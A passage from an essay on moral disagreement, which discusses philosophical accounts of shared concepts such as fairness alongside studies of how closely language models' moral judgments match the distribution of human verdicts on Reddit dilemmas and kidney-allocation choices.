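People can also give the same rating for different reasons. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) distinguishes divergence from representational misalignment. Divergence is the distance between two people's judgments of the same thing, such as the four points between Ruth's and Colin's ratings. Representational misalignment is the kind of difference that similarity judgments can reveal.

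The paper's main example of misalignment is the dispute between Galileo, who believed that the sun was at the centre of the universe, and Pope Urban VIII, who maintained that the Earth was. The sun-centred and Earth-centred models of the time predicted very similar positions for the planets in the sky. If a researcher had asked the two men only for such predictions, for example whether there would be an eclipse on a certain day, their answers would have suggested that they agreed about the solar system. In the same way, Ruth and Colin might both rate an income tax at +2, Ruth because the rich pay more and Colin because everyone pays the same percentage. A model that answered +2 would match both of them and their average, and nobody could tell from the number which idea of fairness it had learned, if any.

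People can also disagree even when the part of their thinking that a researcher has measured is the same. For example, two people may both believe that vaccines come from scientific research but disagree about whether vaccination should be compulsory, because only one of them trusts that research.

Giving both sides of a dispute the same facts should bring them closer together if they disagree only because they lack information, but it can drive them apart if their representations are misaligned, even if neither side is irrational. Oktar and colleagues describe two people who hear a source argue that humans are causing climate change. One assumes the source tends to tell the truth and the other assumes it tends to mislead, so they move further apart the more it argues. Similarly, if Ruth and Colin heard that a new tax would get half its revenue from the richest tenth of households, Ruth might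 raise her rating and Colin might lower his.

How much misalignment researchers find depends on what they measure. Oktar and colleagues point out that if researchers measure only the judgment, misalignment and divergence are the same. If they could measure everything relevant in two people's minds and found it aligned, those two people would reach the same verdicts, provided they reasoned alike. Whether Ruth and Colin "share the concept" of fairness therefore depends partly on whether their weights belong to the concept or only to their use of it, which philosophers have argued about for decades.

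### Rival versions of one concept

One influential answer is that people can share a concept and never stop disputing how to apply it. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. There are no points, referees or seasons, and the champions are the team that plays best. Each team specializes in one aspect of bowling, such as speed, direction, height, swerve or spin, although every bowler needs a little of each. Every team's supporters call their own side the champions and try to win over the rest. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everybody may accept that it is the "effective" champion without accepting that it plays best.

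For Gallie, a concept is essentially contested if it meets seven conditions:

1. It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank those parts in different orders of importance without absurdity.
4. Changing circumstances can change what counts as the achievement, in ways nobody can lay down in advance.
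5. Each side knows that others use the word differently and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. All sides trace their use back to an original example, the exemplar, whose authority they accept.
7. The competition between them plausibly helps to sustain or develop what was good in the exemplar.

Gallie's real examples are art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life. Social justice interested him because it seemed to have only two rival descriptions. On the first, which he linked to liberal morality, a just society gives people what they have earned. On the second, which he linked to socialist morality, people cooperate to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life and share the products so that everyone who cooperates can have one. But he thought that any serious morality contains both, and noted that parents sometimes encourage a child to show what she is worth and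 sometimes to pitch in for the family. If he is right, Ruth and Colin each have both ideas and differ in which they put first when they think about taxes. Their dispute is then the second version, in which they share the concept and weigh its parts differently.

Gallie considered the objection that such people are confusing two concepts. One team might be trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, while both wrongly think they are playing the same game. He conceded that his first five conditions don't rule this out, so he added the last two. Under these, the teams are contesting one championship because each developed its style by imitating the same admired original, and each has noticed something that really was part of that original's play.

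But a common origin does not seem to be enough. American football and soccer both descend from ball games played in 19th-century English schools, and fans of each call their game football, but they are not arguing about who plays one game best. The exemplar of fairness is also hard to identify. Even Gallie's exemplar for democracy was loose, a long tradition of demands and revolts against inequality, and he admitted that the seventh condition might fail for democracy, since rival uses of the word might only worsen existing conflicts.

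Gallie's championship example also illustrates what an average rating measures when a concept is contested. Gallie thought it impossible to find a general principle for deciding which of two teams had done better. A researcher can still average the supporters' ratings, but the result depends on how many supporters each team has and how loudly they cheer. The average identifies the effective champion, which everyone can accept as a fact about the crowd. A model that predicts the average has learned that fact, but may or may not have learned what any of the supporters admire.

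The best-known account of how people can share a concept and still disagree about it is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which separates the concept of justice from the various conceptions of it. People with different conceptions can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained the distinction with the example of a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he would also want the children to apply the instruction to cases he had never thought of, and he might admit that one of his examples was wrong. On Dworkin's account, he has told them to follow the concept of fairness, not his own conception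 of it.

Rawls's formula seems to describe Ruth and Colin well, but words like "arbitrary" and "proper" leave everything they disagree about undecided. Critics can therefore say that the shared concept is too thin to settle much. It rules out a tax on left-handed people, which neither Ruth nor Colin would accept, but it settles only cases that hardly anyone disputes. If the shared concept is that thin, a model's agreement with people on the easy cases may be the only possible evidence that it has the concept. Its answers on the disputed cases would show which conception it applies, or whether it has a stable one at all.

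### Arguments about how to use the word

Gallie, Rawls and Dworkin all assume that people who really disagree about what is fair must be talking about the same thing. Many philosophers have turned this assumption into an argument. In 1952 R. M. Hare reasoned that two people who apply "good" to quite different acts clearly seem to disagree with each other, and that if they do, they must mean the same thing by the word, since otherwise they would be talking past each other.

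Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject this inference. They argue that people can disagree even when nothing they literally say conflicts. Suppose one person says, "There is one proton in a helium nucleus," and another replies, "No, there are two." On a standard theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. But the first speaker has conveyed that there is exactly one, and the second is right to object.

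Plunkett and Sundell's next example is closer to disputes about values. Oscar and Callie are cooking chili together and have both just tasted it. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it is not spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and no fixed fact determines how hot a chili has to be to count as spicy in their kitchen. Each uses a different threshold for the word and says something true by that threshold. They still have something to argue about, because once everyone calls the chili spicy, nobody will add more spice. Plunkett and Sundell call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which each person argues for a way of using a word by using it that way. They think people negotiate in the same way over who counts as "rich" for tax purposes.

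This changes the third version of the flood-wall dispute. Ruth and Colin use "fair" in different senses and agree about everything the charge does, but neither will give up the word. Councils face pressure to repeal taxes that people call unfair, so both care which features make a tax count as "fair". If they had to avoid the word, as in Chalmers's test, they would still disagree about whether the council should keep the charge. Their ratings might then partly be votes on how people should use "fair", and the average would be a kind of poll result. But a rater alone at a screen has nobody to negotiate with and may just be reporting how she uses the word.

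Plunkett and Sundell claim only that this analysis is a strong candidate for any given area of value talk. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, agrees that it captures some value disputes but thinks it gets the order of justification wrong when it makes the best use of a word depend on the social role the word already has. In Ruth's case, the objection would be that she wants people to call the charge unfair because she thinks it is, rather than thinking it unfair because the label would help get it repealed. Rast proposes instead that value words have a core meaning, the minimum that all speakers share, which rests mainly on their need to coordinate their actions. Ruth and Colin would then share some meaning, though perhaps as little as in Rawls's formula.

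### Two planets with the same moral vocabulary

In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a thought experiment to argue that people can apply a moral word to very different acts and still be talking about the same thing. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains that it builds on an older story by Hilary Putnam about a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps, which its people call "water", is a different chemical, XYZ. Most readers feel that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, so an Earthling and her twin who use it are talking about different substances. A causal theory of reference explains this by holding, roughly, that a word refers to whatever regularly causes people to use it.

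Horgan and Timmons told a similar story about "good". In their story, people on Earth apply the word to whatever produces the most happiness overall, while people on Moral Twin Earth apply it to acts that they could will everyone to perform as a universal law. On both planets, people use the word when deciding what to do, tend to act on their judgments about what is good, and treat those judgments as especially important. An Earthling says that it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many, and her twin says that it would not. According to the causal theory, they are talking about different properties, as with "water". But Horgan and Timmons think the two clearly disagree about the same thing, and they conclude that the causal theory is wrong about moral words.

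If they are right, two groups share the concept of "good" when the word plays the same part in their decisions and reactions, even if they give opposite ratings on every disputed case. If a researcher pooled ratings from both planets, the average would combine opposite answers to one question. On the causal theory, it would combine measurements of two different properties, like averaging the boiling points of H₂O and XYZ. The thought experiment also suggests that a model whose ratings had no influence on what it did could reproduce the Earthlings' ratings perfectly and still lack the concept they share with their twins.

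Väyrynen defends Richard Boyd's causal theory, which was one of the original targets. On Boyd's theory, a word refers to a property only if people's use of the word tends, over time, to bring their beliefs about that property closer to the truth, a condition most critics overlook. Väyrynen then asks what would happen if people on both planets went on reasoning about what is good without bias. If they would eventually converge, they had competing theories of the same thing all along, and Boyd's theory gives the answer that Horgan and Timmons want. If they would never converge, then people on at least one planet have unreliable methods, started from beliefs too far from the truth, or use the word for a different purpose, and it is no longer clear that the two groups are talking about the same thing.

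Other critics have attacked the intuition more directly. One of them, Jorn Sonderholm, tried to show that people's intuitions about the story are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons respond to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Plunkett and Sundell's argument also weakens the case, because if people can disagree without meaning the same thing, the feeling that people on the two planets disagree proves little about what "good" refers to.

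Väyrynen's reply suggests that we can learn whether people share a concept by watching whether and how their judgments change as they reason further. A rating study usually records each person's answer once, before that further reasoning.

### How far word meanings vary between people

Psychologists have tried to measure how often people have different ideas of the same word. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 American participants online and gave each of them one target, either an animal, such as a finch, or a politician, such as Donald Trump. The participants saw 36 pairs made from the other nine animals or politicians and said which member of each pair was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each pair came up twice, and on average people gave the same answer both times for 88% of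 the pairs, so they weren't answering at random.

The corresponding figure between people averaged 50%, with no significant difference between animals and politicians. This is better treated as an index of reliability between people than as a plain rate of agreement. If a share p of people choose one of two options, the chance that two random people give the same answer is p² + (1 − p)², which is never appreciably below one half, yet the figures for individual targets go down to 33%. So Marti and colleagues can't be quite right to take the 50% to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree on a typical question.

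The stronger evidence comes from their statistical model, which sorted the roughly 90 people who had judged each target into groups with similar answers. The model doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. Before the answers are included, a person's probability of joining an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and she has a small chance of starting a new one (1 in 90 for the last of 90 people). The model then combines these probabilities with how well each person's 36 answers fit each group, so it adds a new group only if doing so explains the answers clearly better.

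Marti and colleagues also had to decide how much two people's answers could differ before the model treated them as having different concepts. They allowed as much inconsistency between members of a group as they had found within a single person. In the model, a group's probability of giving a particular answer follows a U-shaped distribution, Beta(α, α), which makes most groups nearly unanimous on each question. Two answers from the same group then agree with probability (1 + α)/(1 + 2α), or 0.88 with α at 0.16.

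A second experiment used features instead of similarities. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a finch smart?" The results were much the same:

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Groups found from similarity judgments | 5 to 13 | 9 to 19 |
| Groups found from features | 6 to 11 | 6 to 16 |
| Chance that two random people fall in the same group (similarity judgments) | 14% to 70% | 13% to 33% |

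The ranges cover the different targets. To estimate how many variants exist in the whole population, the team borrowed a method ecologists use to count species. If many species appear only once in a sample, the sample has probably missed others. The team applied the same logic to groups containing only one person and estimated that each word has between about 5 and 50 variants.

People were mostly unaware of these differences. For each answer, participants in the first experiment also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They tended to guess about two thirds whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%, and reliably guessed higher only when agreement was above 80%. A rater who uses "fair" in an unusual sense is therefore unlikely to notice, and asking raters whether they understood the question won't reveal the problem.

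The results show stable differences between people that carelessness alone doesn't explain, but they don't show that people have different concepts, as in the third version of the tax dispute. Someone who thinks about how animals live may judge a penguin more similar to a whale than to a finch, while someone who thinks about anatomy may choose the finch. Both know that penguins swim and have feathers, but they weigh the two facts differently. Under the model, a large enough difference of this kind would count as two concepts. The model could also split gradual variation into separate groups. People's consistency with themselves may be somewhat inflated too, because they saw each question twice in one session and could have remembered their first answer.

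Politicians raise a further problem because people who admire Trump and people who despise him are thinking of the same man. They differ in what they believe about him and in what they care about. In the feature experiment, most participants agreed that he was rich and not humble, but they were divided on whether he was interesting. Most also agreed that seals were slippery and had no feathers, but participants disagreed about whether seals were graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have understood a word like "interesting" in different ways. The greater number of variants for politicians fits the idea that people's representations vary more where politics is involved, but it doesn't show how much of the variation is in the meanings of words.

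### Are abstract words more personal?

Neither experiment tested value words. Words like "fair" and "freedom" are abstract, and nobody can point to fairness the way they can point to a finch, so people's ideas of them might vary more. In *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, Wang and Bi (2021) compared 20 adults' ratings of how 90 words relate to each other, and also the patterns of brain activity that each word produced. On both measures, people differed more as the words became more abstract. The sample was small, but two very different methods gave the same result.

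A larger set of brain-imaging data suggests the opposite. In *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026) scanned people while they rated how familiar they were with nouns. The study used 806 nouns in all, across three experiments with 44, 44 and 23 participants. For each noun, they measured how consistent the pattern of brain activity was from person to person and compared this with published ratings of how concrete the noun is. The patterns were less consistent for more concrete nouns. In the default mode network, a set of connected brain regions, the correlations were −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38. They remained negative after corrections for word frequency, how early people learn the words and several other properties.

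Mazurchuk and colleagues' result, presented as a conference poster, concerns only brain activity, so it doesn't affect Wang and Bi's finding about people's ratings. It does weaken the claim that abstract words are more personal by nature. Mazurchuk and colleagues suggest that abstract nouns draw on social and emotional experience much as concrete nouns draw on sight and touch. If so, "unfair" might produce a very similar reaction in Ruth and Colin. That still wouldn't show that they have the same idea of which taxes are unfair, since two people can feel the same indignation about opposite things.

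People's writing offers another kind of evidence. Johns (2024), in *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings*, collected the posts of 500 Reddit users, between 3.8 and 32.3 million words from each, and built a separate model of word meanings for every user from the contexts in which that user's words appeared. The meanings varied significantly between users, and a word's concreteness explained part of the variation. But this method picks up differences in what people talk about as well as in what they mean. A nurse and a car enthusiast would use "care" alongside very different words, and might still agree about what caring for someone involves.

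Lumping all abstract words together may partly explain the conflicting results. In *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers in the field, Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023) report that abstract concepts vary more between people and cultures than concrete ones do, but also stress that abstract concepts differ greatly from one another. For example, concepts of emotion rely more on sensations inside the body, while concepts of quantity and time rely more on the outward senses and movement. A word like "fair" is arguably social, emotional and quantitative at once. Banks and colleagues also cite evidence that people ask for clarification more often when discussing abstract matters. Ruth and Colin could do this if they met, but people who fill in a rating form separately can't.

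### Differences between languages and political camps

If speakers of the same language differ this much, speakers of different languages probably differ more. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared about a thousand word meanings across 41 languages by checking whether a word and its translation have similar neighbours, that is, words used in similar contexts. Translations matched best for numbers and family relationships and much less well for animals, plants, tools and everyday actions. They also matched better between languages whose speakers have similar cultures. The dictionary translation of "fair" may therefore have rather different associations for speakers of another language. The same uncertainty applies to averages of ratings collected in several languages.

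One part of word meaning seems to be very widely shared. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood began asking people to place words on scales between opposites, such as good and bad, strong and weak, or fast and slow. He and his colleagues later repeated the work in more than twenty language communities. A few dimensions accounted for most of the differences between words, and the most important one consistently ran from good to bad.

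Osgood's finding helps explain why models do well at rating value words, and why such ratings reveal little about disputed concepts. Ruth and Colin would both put "fair" near the good end of the scale. So would most people who argue about taxes, since they argue over the word because it is a form of praise. A model can learn from almost any text that fairness is good. To predict which taxes Ruth would call fair, it has to learn much more, and the good-or-bad rating doesn't test whether it has.

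The clearest evidence of differences between political camps is that they weight moral considerations differently. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) asked Americans how relevant various considerations were to deciding whether something was right or wrong. Liberals gave the most weight to harm and fairness, while conservatives weighted harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity more evenly. Brandt (2022) came closer to measuring misalignment. According to Oktar and colleagues, he estimated how strongly each person connected pairs of political concepts, such as gay rights and gun ownership, and compared these patterns across people. But gay rights and gun ownership are matters of policy, and people can connect them differently while meaning the same thing by "fair" or "freedom".

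A study of the value words themselves could combine the two approaches. Liberals and conservatives would judge how similar "fair", "equal", "deserved" and "free" are in meaning, then rate the same twenty taxes with all the facts supplied. If both camps judged the words similarly, and the same few considerations explained their ratings but with different weights, the average would describe a compromise between people who share a concept of fairness. If "fair" were close to "equal" for one camp and close to "deserved" for the other, and considerations that decided one camp's ratings played no part in the other's, there would be good reason to stop averaging their answers.

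## Does the agreement hold on the cases people dispute?

The tests described so far contain few disputed cases or give them little weight, so a model can score well however it answers them. A more direct test is to collect many real disputes, record how people divided over each, and check whether a model's answers divide in the same way. Researchers call such a match distributional alignment because it covers the whole spread of answers, not only the average.

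Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They found that models matched people's verdicts closely where nearly everyone agreed, but much less closely where people were split.

### 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum

The forum has more than 22 million subscribers. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, on matters such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, along with 684,360 direct replies. Most commenters give one of two standard verdicts, "not the asshole" or "you're the asshole". The team recoded these as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and dropped rarer verdicts, such as everyone being at fault.

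Language models train on a lot of Reddit text, so a model might remember how the forum had judged a post. To prevent this, the team had GPT-4o-mini retell each post as a short account without the forum's jargon. They then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each account seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% it never recognised. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

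The models judged summaries of the posts, which could omit details that people had when they judged the originals. In one published example, a 16-year-old starts work as a cashier and breaks a rule she didn't know about, and her older sister, who supervises her, writes her up. The summary doesn't say which sister asked the forum for a verdict, yet the models had to say whether "the main actor" had behaved acceptably. If a model judged the wrong sister, its misunderstanding could be counted as a moral disagreement with the commenters.

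For each dilemma, the team calculated the consensus level, the share of commenters who gave the majority verdict. It runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity. Each fifth of that range contains 323 or 324 dilemmas, so closely disputed cases count as much as clear ones.

The team then put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgments, using a setting that lets its answers vary. The measure of agreement is

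gap = |share of people who answered "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that were "acceptable"|.

If 60% of commenters call an act acceptable and the model does so in 95% of its answers, the gap is 0.35. Russo and colleagues put the average gap at 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models, although their detailed results list the three Claude models at 0.29 to 0.33. Models from Meta, Mistral and other developers had gaps of 0.31 to 0.34. A panel that drew its answers from all the models had the smallest gap, at 0.22. Asking a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender didn't help, with gaps of 0.27 to 0.29. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

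On the most evenly split dilemmas, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

### What simple rules would score

These gaps are hard to interpret without something to compare them with. Consider a model that always gives the majority verdict. If 95% of people hold that verdict, the model's gap is 0.05, and if 55% hold it, the gap is 0.45. In general, its gap is 1 minus the consensus level. The table compares this rule with two others, using the middle of each consensus band:

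| Consensus level | Always gives the majority verdict | Gives each verdict half the time | Gives the majority verdict three times in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

A model that always sides with the majority would therefore show the pattern that Russo and colleagues found. Its gap would grow ninefold from the clearest dilemmas to the most disputed ones, a steeper rise than the GPT models showed, even though it never misjudged which side most people were on. So at least part of the result follows from models giving the same answer repeatedly.

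The averages are less favorable to the models. The best GPT models had an average gap of 0.25, but so would a model that ignored the dilemma and split its answers evenly every time. This gap therefore doesn't show whether a model knows the majority view in every case or in none. Correlation would distinguish the two. If the majority found the act acceptable in about half the dilemmas, the answers of a model that always followed the majority would correlate at about 0.87 with the human shares, while the evenly split answers wouldn't correlate with them at all.

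The GPT models' results fall between these rules. On the most disputed dilemmas, their gap of 0.34 is smaller than the majority rule's 0.45, so their answers must have varied to some extent. But if they averaged 0.25 overall, they averaged about 0.23 on the other four bands, where the dilemmas are clearer. That is slightly worse than the majority rule's 0.20, so they must sometimes have taken the minority's side or varied their answers where people mostly agreed.

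The last column of the table gives a stricter standard. A model that could predict the majority view, but not which dilemmas were controversial, could halve the average gap by giving the minority's verdict a quarter of the time. None of the models did that well.

### Who should get the kidney?

In another study, the models did more than repeat the majority's answer. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models choices that earlier researchers had put to people. In each, the respondent had to choose which of two patients should get a donated kidney.

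The first set has 14 choices between patients who differ in age, past drinking, or number of dependent family members. In nine, the patients differ in only one of these respects, and in the other five, the respondent has to weigh one against another. Each model answered the set 60 times. About 17% of people's answers differed from the majority choice. The models differed from their own usual choice far less often, ranging from 0.24% of answers for Llama 3.3 to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

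Researchers wrote another set of choices about which patient should get a transplant, making some clear and others likely to divide people. When one patient was better placed in every respect, over 90% of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models. In several of the divisive choices, most models consistently chose the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours she would work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to how long she had waited and whether she was obese. One-sided answering can't explain this disagreement, because a model that always followed the majority would never choose the patient most people rejected. The models seem to weigh the considerations differently from most people, and those weights decide the choice when neither patient is better placed in every respect.

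Dickerson and colleagues also claim that people combine considerations more flexibly than models do. They compared 289 people with the models on eight patient profiles, which varied by age (young or old), drinking (light or heavy) and health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission). People generally put age before drinking, but they might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Such a rule is called lexicographic because, as in alphabetical order, later considerations matter only when earlier ones are tied.

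But the human pattern comes from pooled answers, which can look flexible even if each person follows a rigid rule. Suppose 40% of people always decide by age, 35% always decide by drinking, and 25% always decide by health, using age only to break ties. Between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in equal health, 65% choose the young patient. If the young patient has also had cancer and the old one is healthy, 60% choose the old one. The group seems to trade age off against the other considerations, although nobody in it does. To show that people are more flexible than models, Dickerson and colleagues would have to compare each model with individuals.

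They then repeated the first set of choices with the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly evenly across the choices, but the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. This is separate from the finding that models vary less than a crowd. A person who flips a coin reports that she can't settle the question herself, whereas the variation in a crowd doesn't show how certain each person is. A crowd can split evenly when everyone in it is certain, or agree when they all find the choice very hard.

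Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models, meaning they trained them further, on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more decisions from each person. When flipping a coin was not an option, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77%. However, a decision tree, a simple statistical method, reached 78% after training on only the same decisions. The improvement therefore probably came from the examples and depended little on what the model had already learned about morality.

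After training, the models did choose the coin, but often in the wrong cases. In over 60% of the cases where they flipped it, the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models had no information about the person whose answer they had to predict. Suppose each person flips the coin in a random fifth of cases. A model that also flipped in a random fifth would match that rate exactly, but the person would have made a choice in 80% of the cases where the model flipped, and the model would miss 80% of the person's flips.

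### One model and a crowd

Both studies compare many answers from one model with one answer from each of many people. The randomness in a model's answers has no obvious connection to the reasons 32 people disagree. Wu and Dreher (2026) point out in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* that drawing more answers from the same model doesn't add independent respondents.

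It helps to ask what gap a single person would have. Take a commenter who would give the same verdict however often someone asked her. On a dilemma with consensus level c, a share c of commenters hold the majority verdict and have a gap of 1 − c, and the remaining 1 − c hold the minority verdict and have a gap of c. The average commenter's gap is therefore

c(1 − c) + (1 − c)c = 2c(1 − c).

The typical commenter differs from the crowd by about 0.50 on the most disputed dilemmas, 0.10 on the clearest, and about 0.33 on average over the whole set. The best GPT models, at 0.25, were closer to the crowd than the typical commenter is. The typical commenter still has a concept of acceptable behaviour, so a large gap can't show that a model lacks one.

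Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison on practical grounds, arguing that the spread of a model's answers matters when many people consult it, though they do not treat the model as a population. If people in general divided 55 to 45 on a case, and a thousand people facing it each asked a friend, about 450 would hear the minority view. If they all asked a model that always gave the majority verdict, none would. This influence on people is a good reason to care about the gap, but it reveals little about the concepts the model has learned.

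Closing the gap wouldn't necessarily produce good advice either. A model that matched the crowd perfectly would tell 550 of the thousand people that they had behaved acceptably and tell the other 450, who had done the same thing, that they hadn't. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that users usually see only one reply, and suggest that a single reply could set out several views.

Russo and colleagues warn that the forum's users are people who spend time online and are comfortable discussing personal matters in public, so their judgments may not represent everyone's. Users also chose which posts to answer and could read earlier comments before giving a verdict. An early run of "you're the asshole" may put off people who disagree, or persuade them, which would make the consensus look stronger than it was. Every post also tells only one party's side of the story. The filter kept only summaries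 that GPT-4o-mini didn't recognise as typical of the forum, so the 1,618 dilemmas may not represent what the forum usually discusses.

### Asking how much people disagree

A researcher can test what a model has learned about disagreement by asking it directly how people's ratings would vary. In their 2026 follow-up, Dillion and colleagues compared several such questions with repeated sampling, in which each model rated every scenario 500 times. They used 144 moral scenarios rated by 727 Americans, a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. One question asked what share of people would choose each rating from −4 to +4. Another asked for the mean and standard deviation, from which the team calculated the share for each rating by assuming a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale.

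Total variation distance, one of their measures of error, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. With only two possible answers, it equals the gap that Russo and colleagues used. Repeated sampling was consistently among the worst methods on this measure and two others. The best method depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when it stated the shares outright, and GPT-3.5 did better with the mean and standard deviation. Repeated sampling also did worst for both models the team tested on an international survey of family values.

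A model that answers "acceptable" every time may still be able to report that people are divided. Russo and colleagues didn't ask their models how the forum had voted, so the gaps they measured show how one-sided the models' verdicts were, but not how accurately the models could have reported the division.

The models were much better at predicting what people think on average than at predicting where they disagree. All the models' moral ratings correlated at 0.93 or more with the average human ratings. On the same scenarios, GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of human ratings correlated at only 0.53 with the actual values, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did worse, at 0.32 and 0.35.

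The models also made larger errors on the scenarios that divided people more. When the standard deviation of the human ratings was one point higher, the models' ratings were typically about one point further from the human average. Confusing sentences explain part of this, but the relationship remained when Dillion and colleagues accounted for how confusing people had found each scenario. GPT-5 was less confident about scenarios that people disagreed on, but its confidence was almost unrelated to how far its rating was from the human average.

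Dillion and colleagues use the same findings to answer Schröder's study of reworded scenarios, where the models' correlations with people were only 0.46 to 0.64. They rewrote 72 scenarios so that the meaning changed but the sentences still made sense, and the correlations on these were 0.89 to 0.95. People found Schröder's rewritten scenarios more confusing than Dillion's and gave them more varied ratings. On Schröder's scenarios, the models' average error was 1.08 points larger for the new wording than for the old. Allowing for confusion and variation in people's ratings reduced this difference to 0.44 points, and it was no longer statistically significant.

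This answers only part of Schröder's criticism. With 30 pairs of scenarios, the remaining difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than one point. People's ratings vary when a sentence is unclear and also when they disagree about a clear one, so adjusting for that variation also removes some of what a test on disputed cases is meant to detect. Dillion and colleagues accept that their adjustment can't separate unclear wording from disagreement, and that models may do worse on harder cases.

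### The reasons people and models give

Commenters on the forum usually explain their verdicts, and Russo and colleagues asked the models to do the same. They used a language model called Value Kaleidoscope to pick out the values mentioned in each explanation. It produced 3,783 different phrases, many as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". The team grouped similar phrases by computer, and five people then checked the groups and merged some, which left 60 values.

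Nine values, including autonomy, care, respect and honesty, were among the ten most common for both people and models. But each group's top ten accounted for 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations and only 35.2% of those in people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People mentioned inclusivity, convenience and communication, among other values, more often than the models did.

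Models may use a narrower range of words than people do and still raise as wide a range of concerns. The human explanations come from thousands of writers with different styles, while each model tends to use the same phrasing across answers. If one commenter writes "it's your money" and another writes "he's a grown man", the program may well record two different values, where a model would have called both "autonomy". To find out how much of the difference comes from style, researchers could compare a model with one prolific commenter, or have people rewrite the models' explanations in their own words before counting the values.

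Russo and colleagues also tried to repair both problems, the one-sided verdicts and the narrow reasons, with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. It works in four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human explanations.
2. Use these frequencies to build a separate set for each topic, such as family or work. The topic's frequencies are a draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to 1. A setting controls how far they may depart from the overall frequencies.
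3. For each answer the model is to give, draw a small set of values at random from the topic's frequencies, and give each a weight.
4. Tell the model that these weights are its moral profile, and that its judgment should depend entirely on them.

The model then answered once as someone who cares mostly about honesty and family, and once as someone who cares mostly about freedom. The average gap fell from the panel's 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most disputed dilemmas. The share of mentions going to the ten values that models mention most fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. This second improvement was almost guaranteed, since the instructions named the values to use.

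The smaller gap is more impressive because the profiles contain no verdicts. It is also smaller than the 0.12 gap for a model that has only the majority view and gives it three times in four. Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty, brought no improvement, so variety alone may not be enough. The team did not test profiles drawn evenly from the same 60 values, so it is unclear whether the human frequencies matter or whether any detailed and varied instructions would spread the answers out. The team also built the profiles from explanations in the same dataset and describes no separate set of dilemmas for testing them.

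The figure of 0.05 is also surprisingly low. Even if a model's chance of answering "acceptable" exactly matched the human share, 32 answers would rarely reproduce that share exactly, just as 32 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 16 heads. On an evenly split dilemma, the average miss would be about 0.07, and no model that answers independently each time should be expected to do better. Perhaps the calculation let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Until someone repeats the test on new dilemmas, it is safer to conclude that varied value profiles make a model's verdicts less one-sided, rather than that they make those verdicts match the crowd's.

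### Same verdict, different grounds

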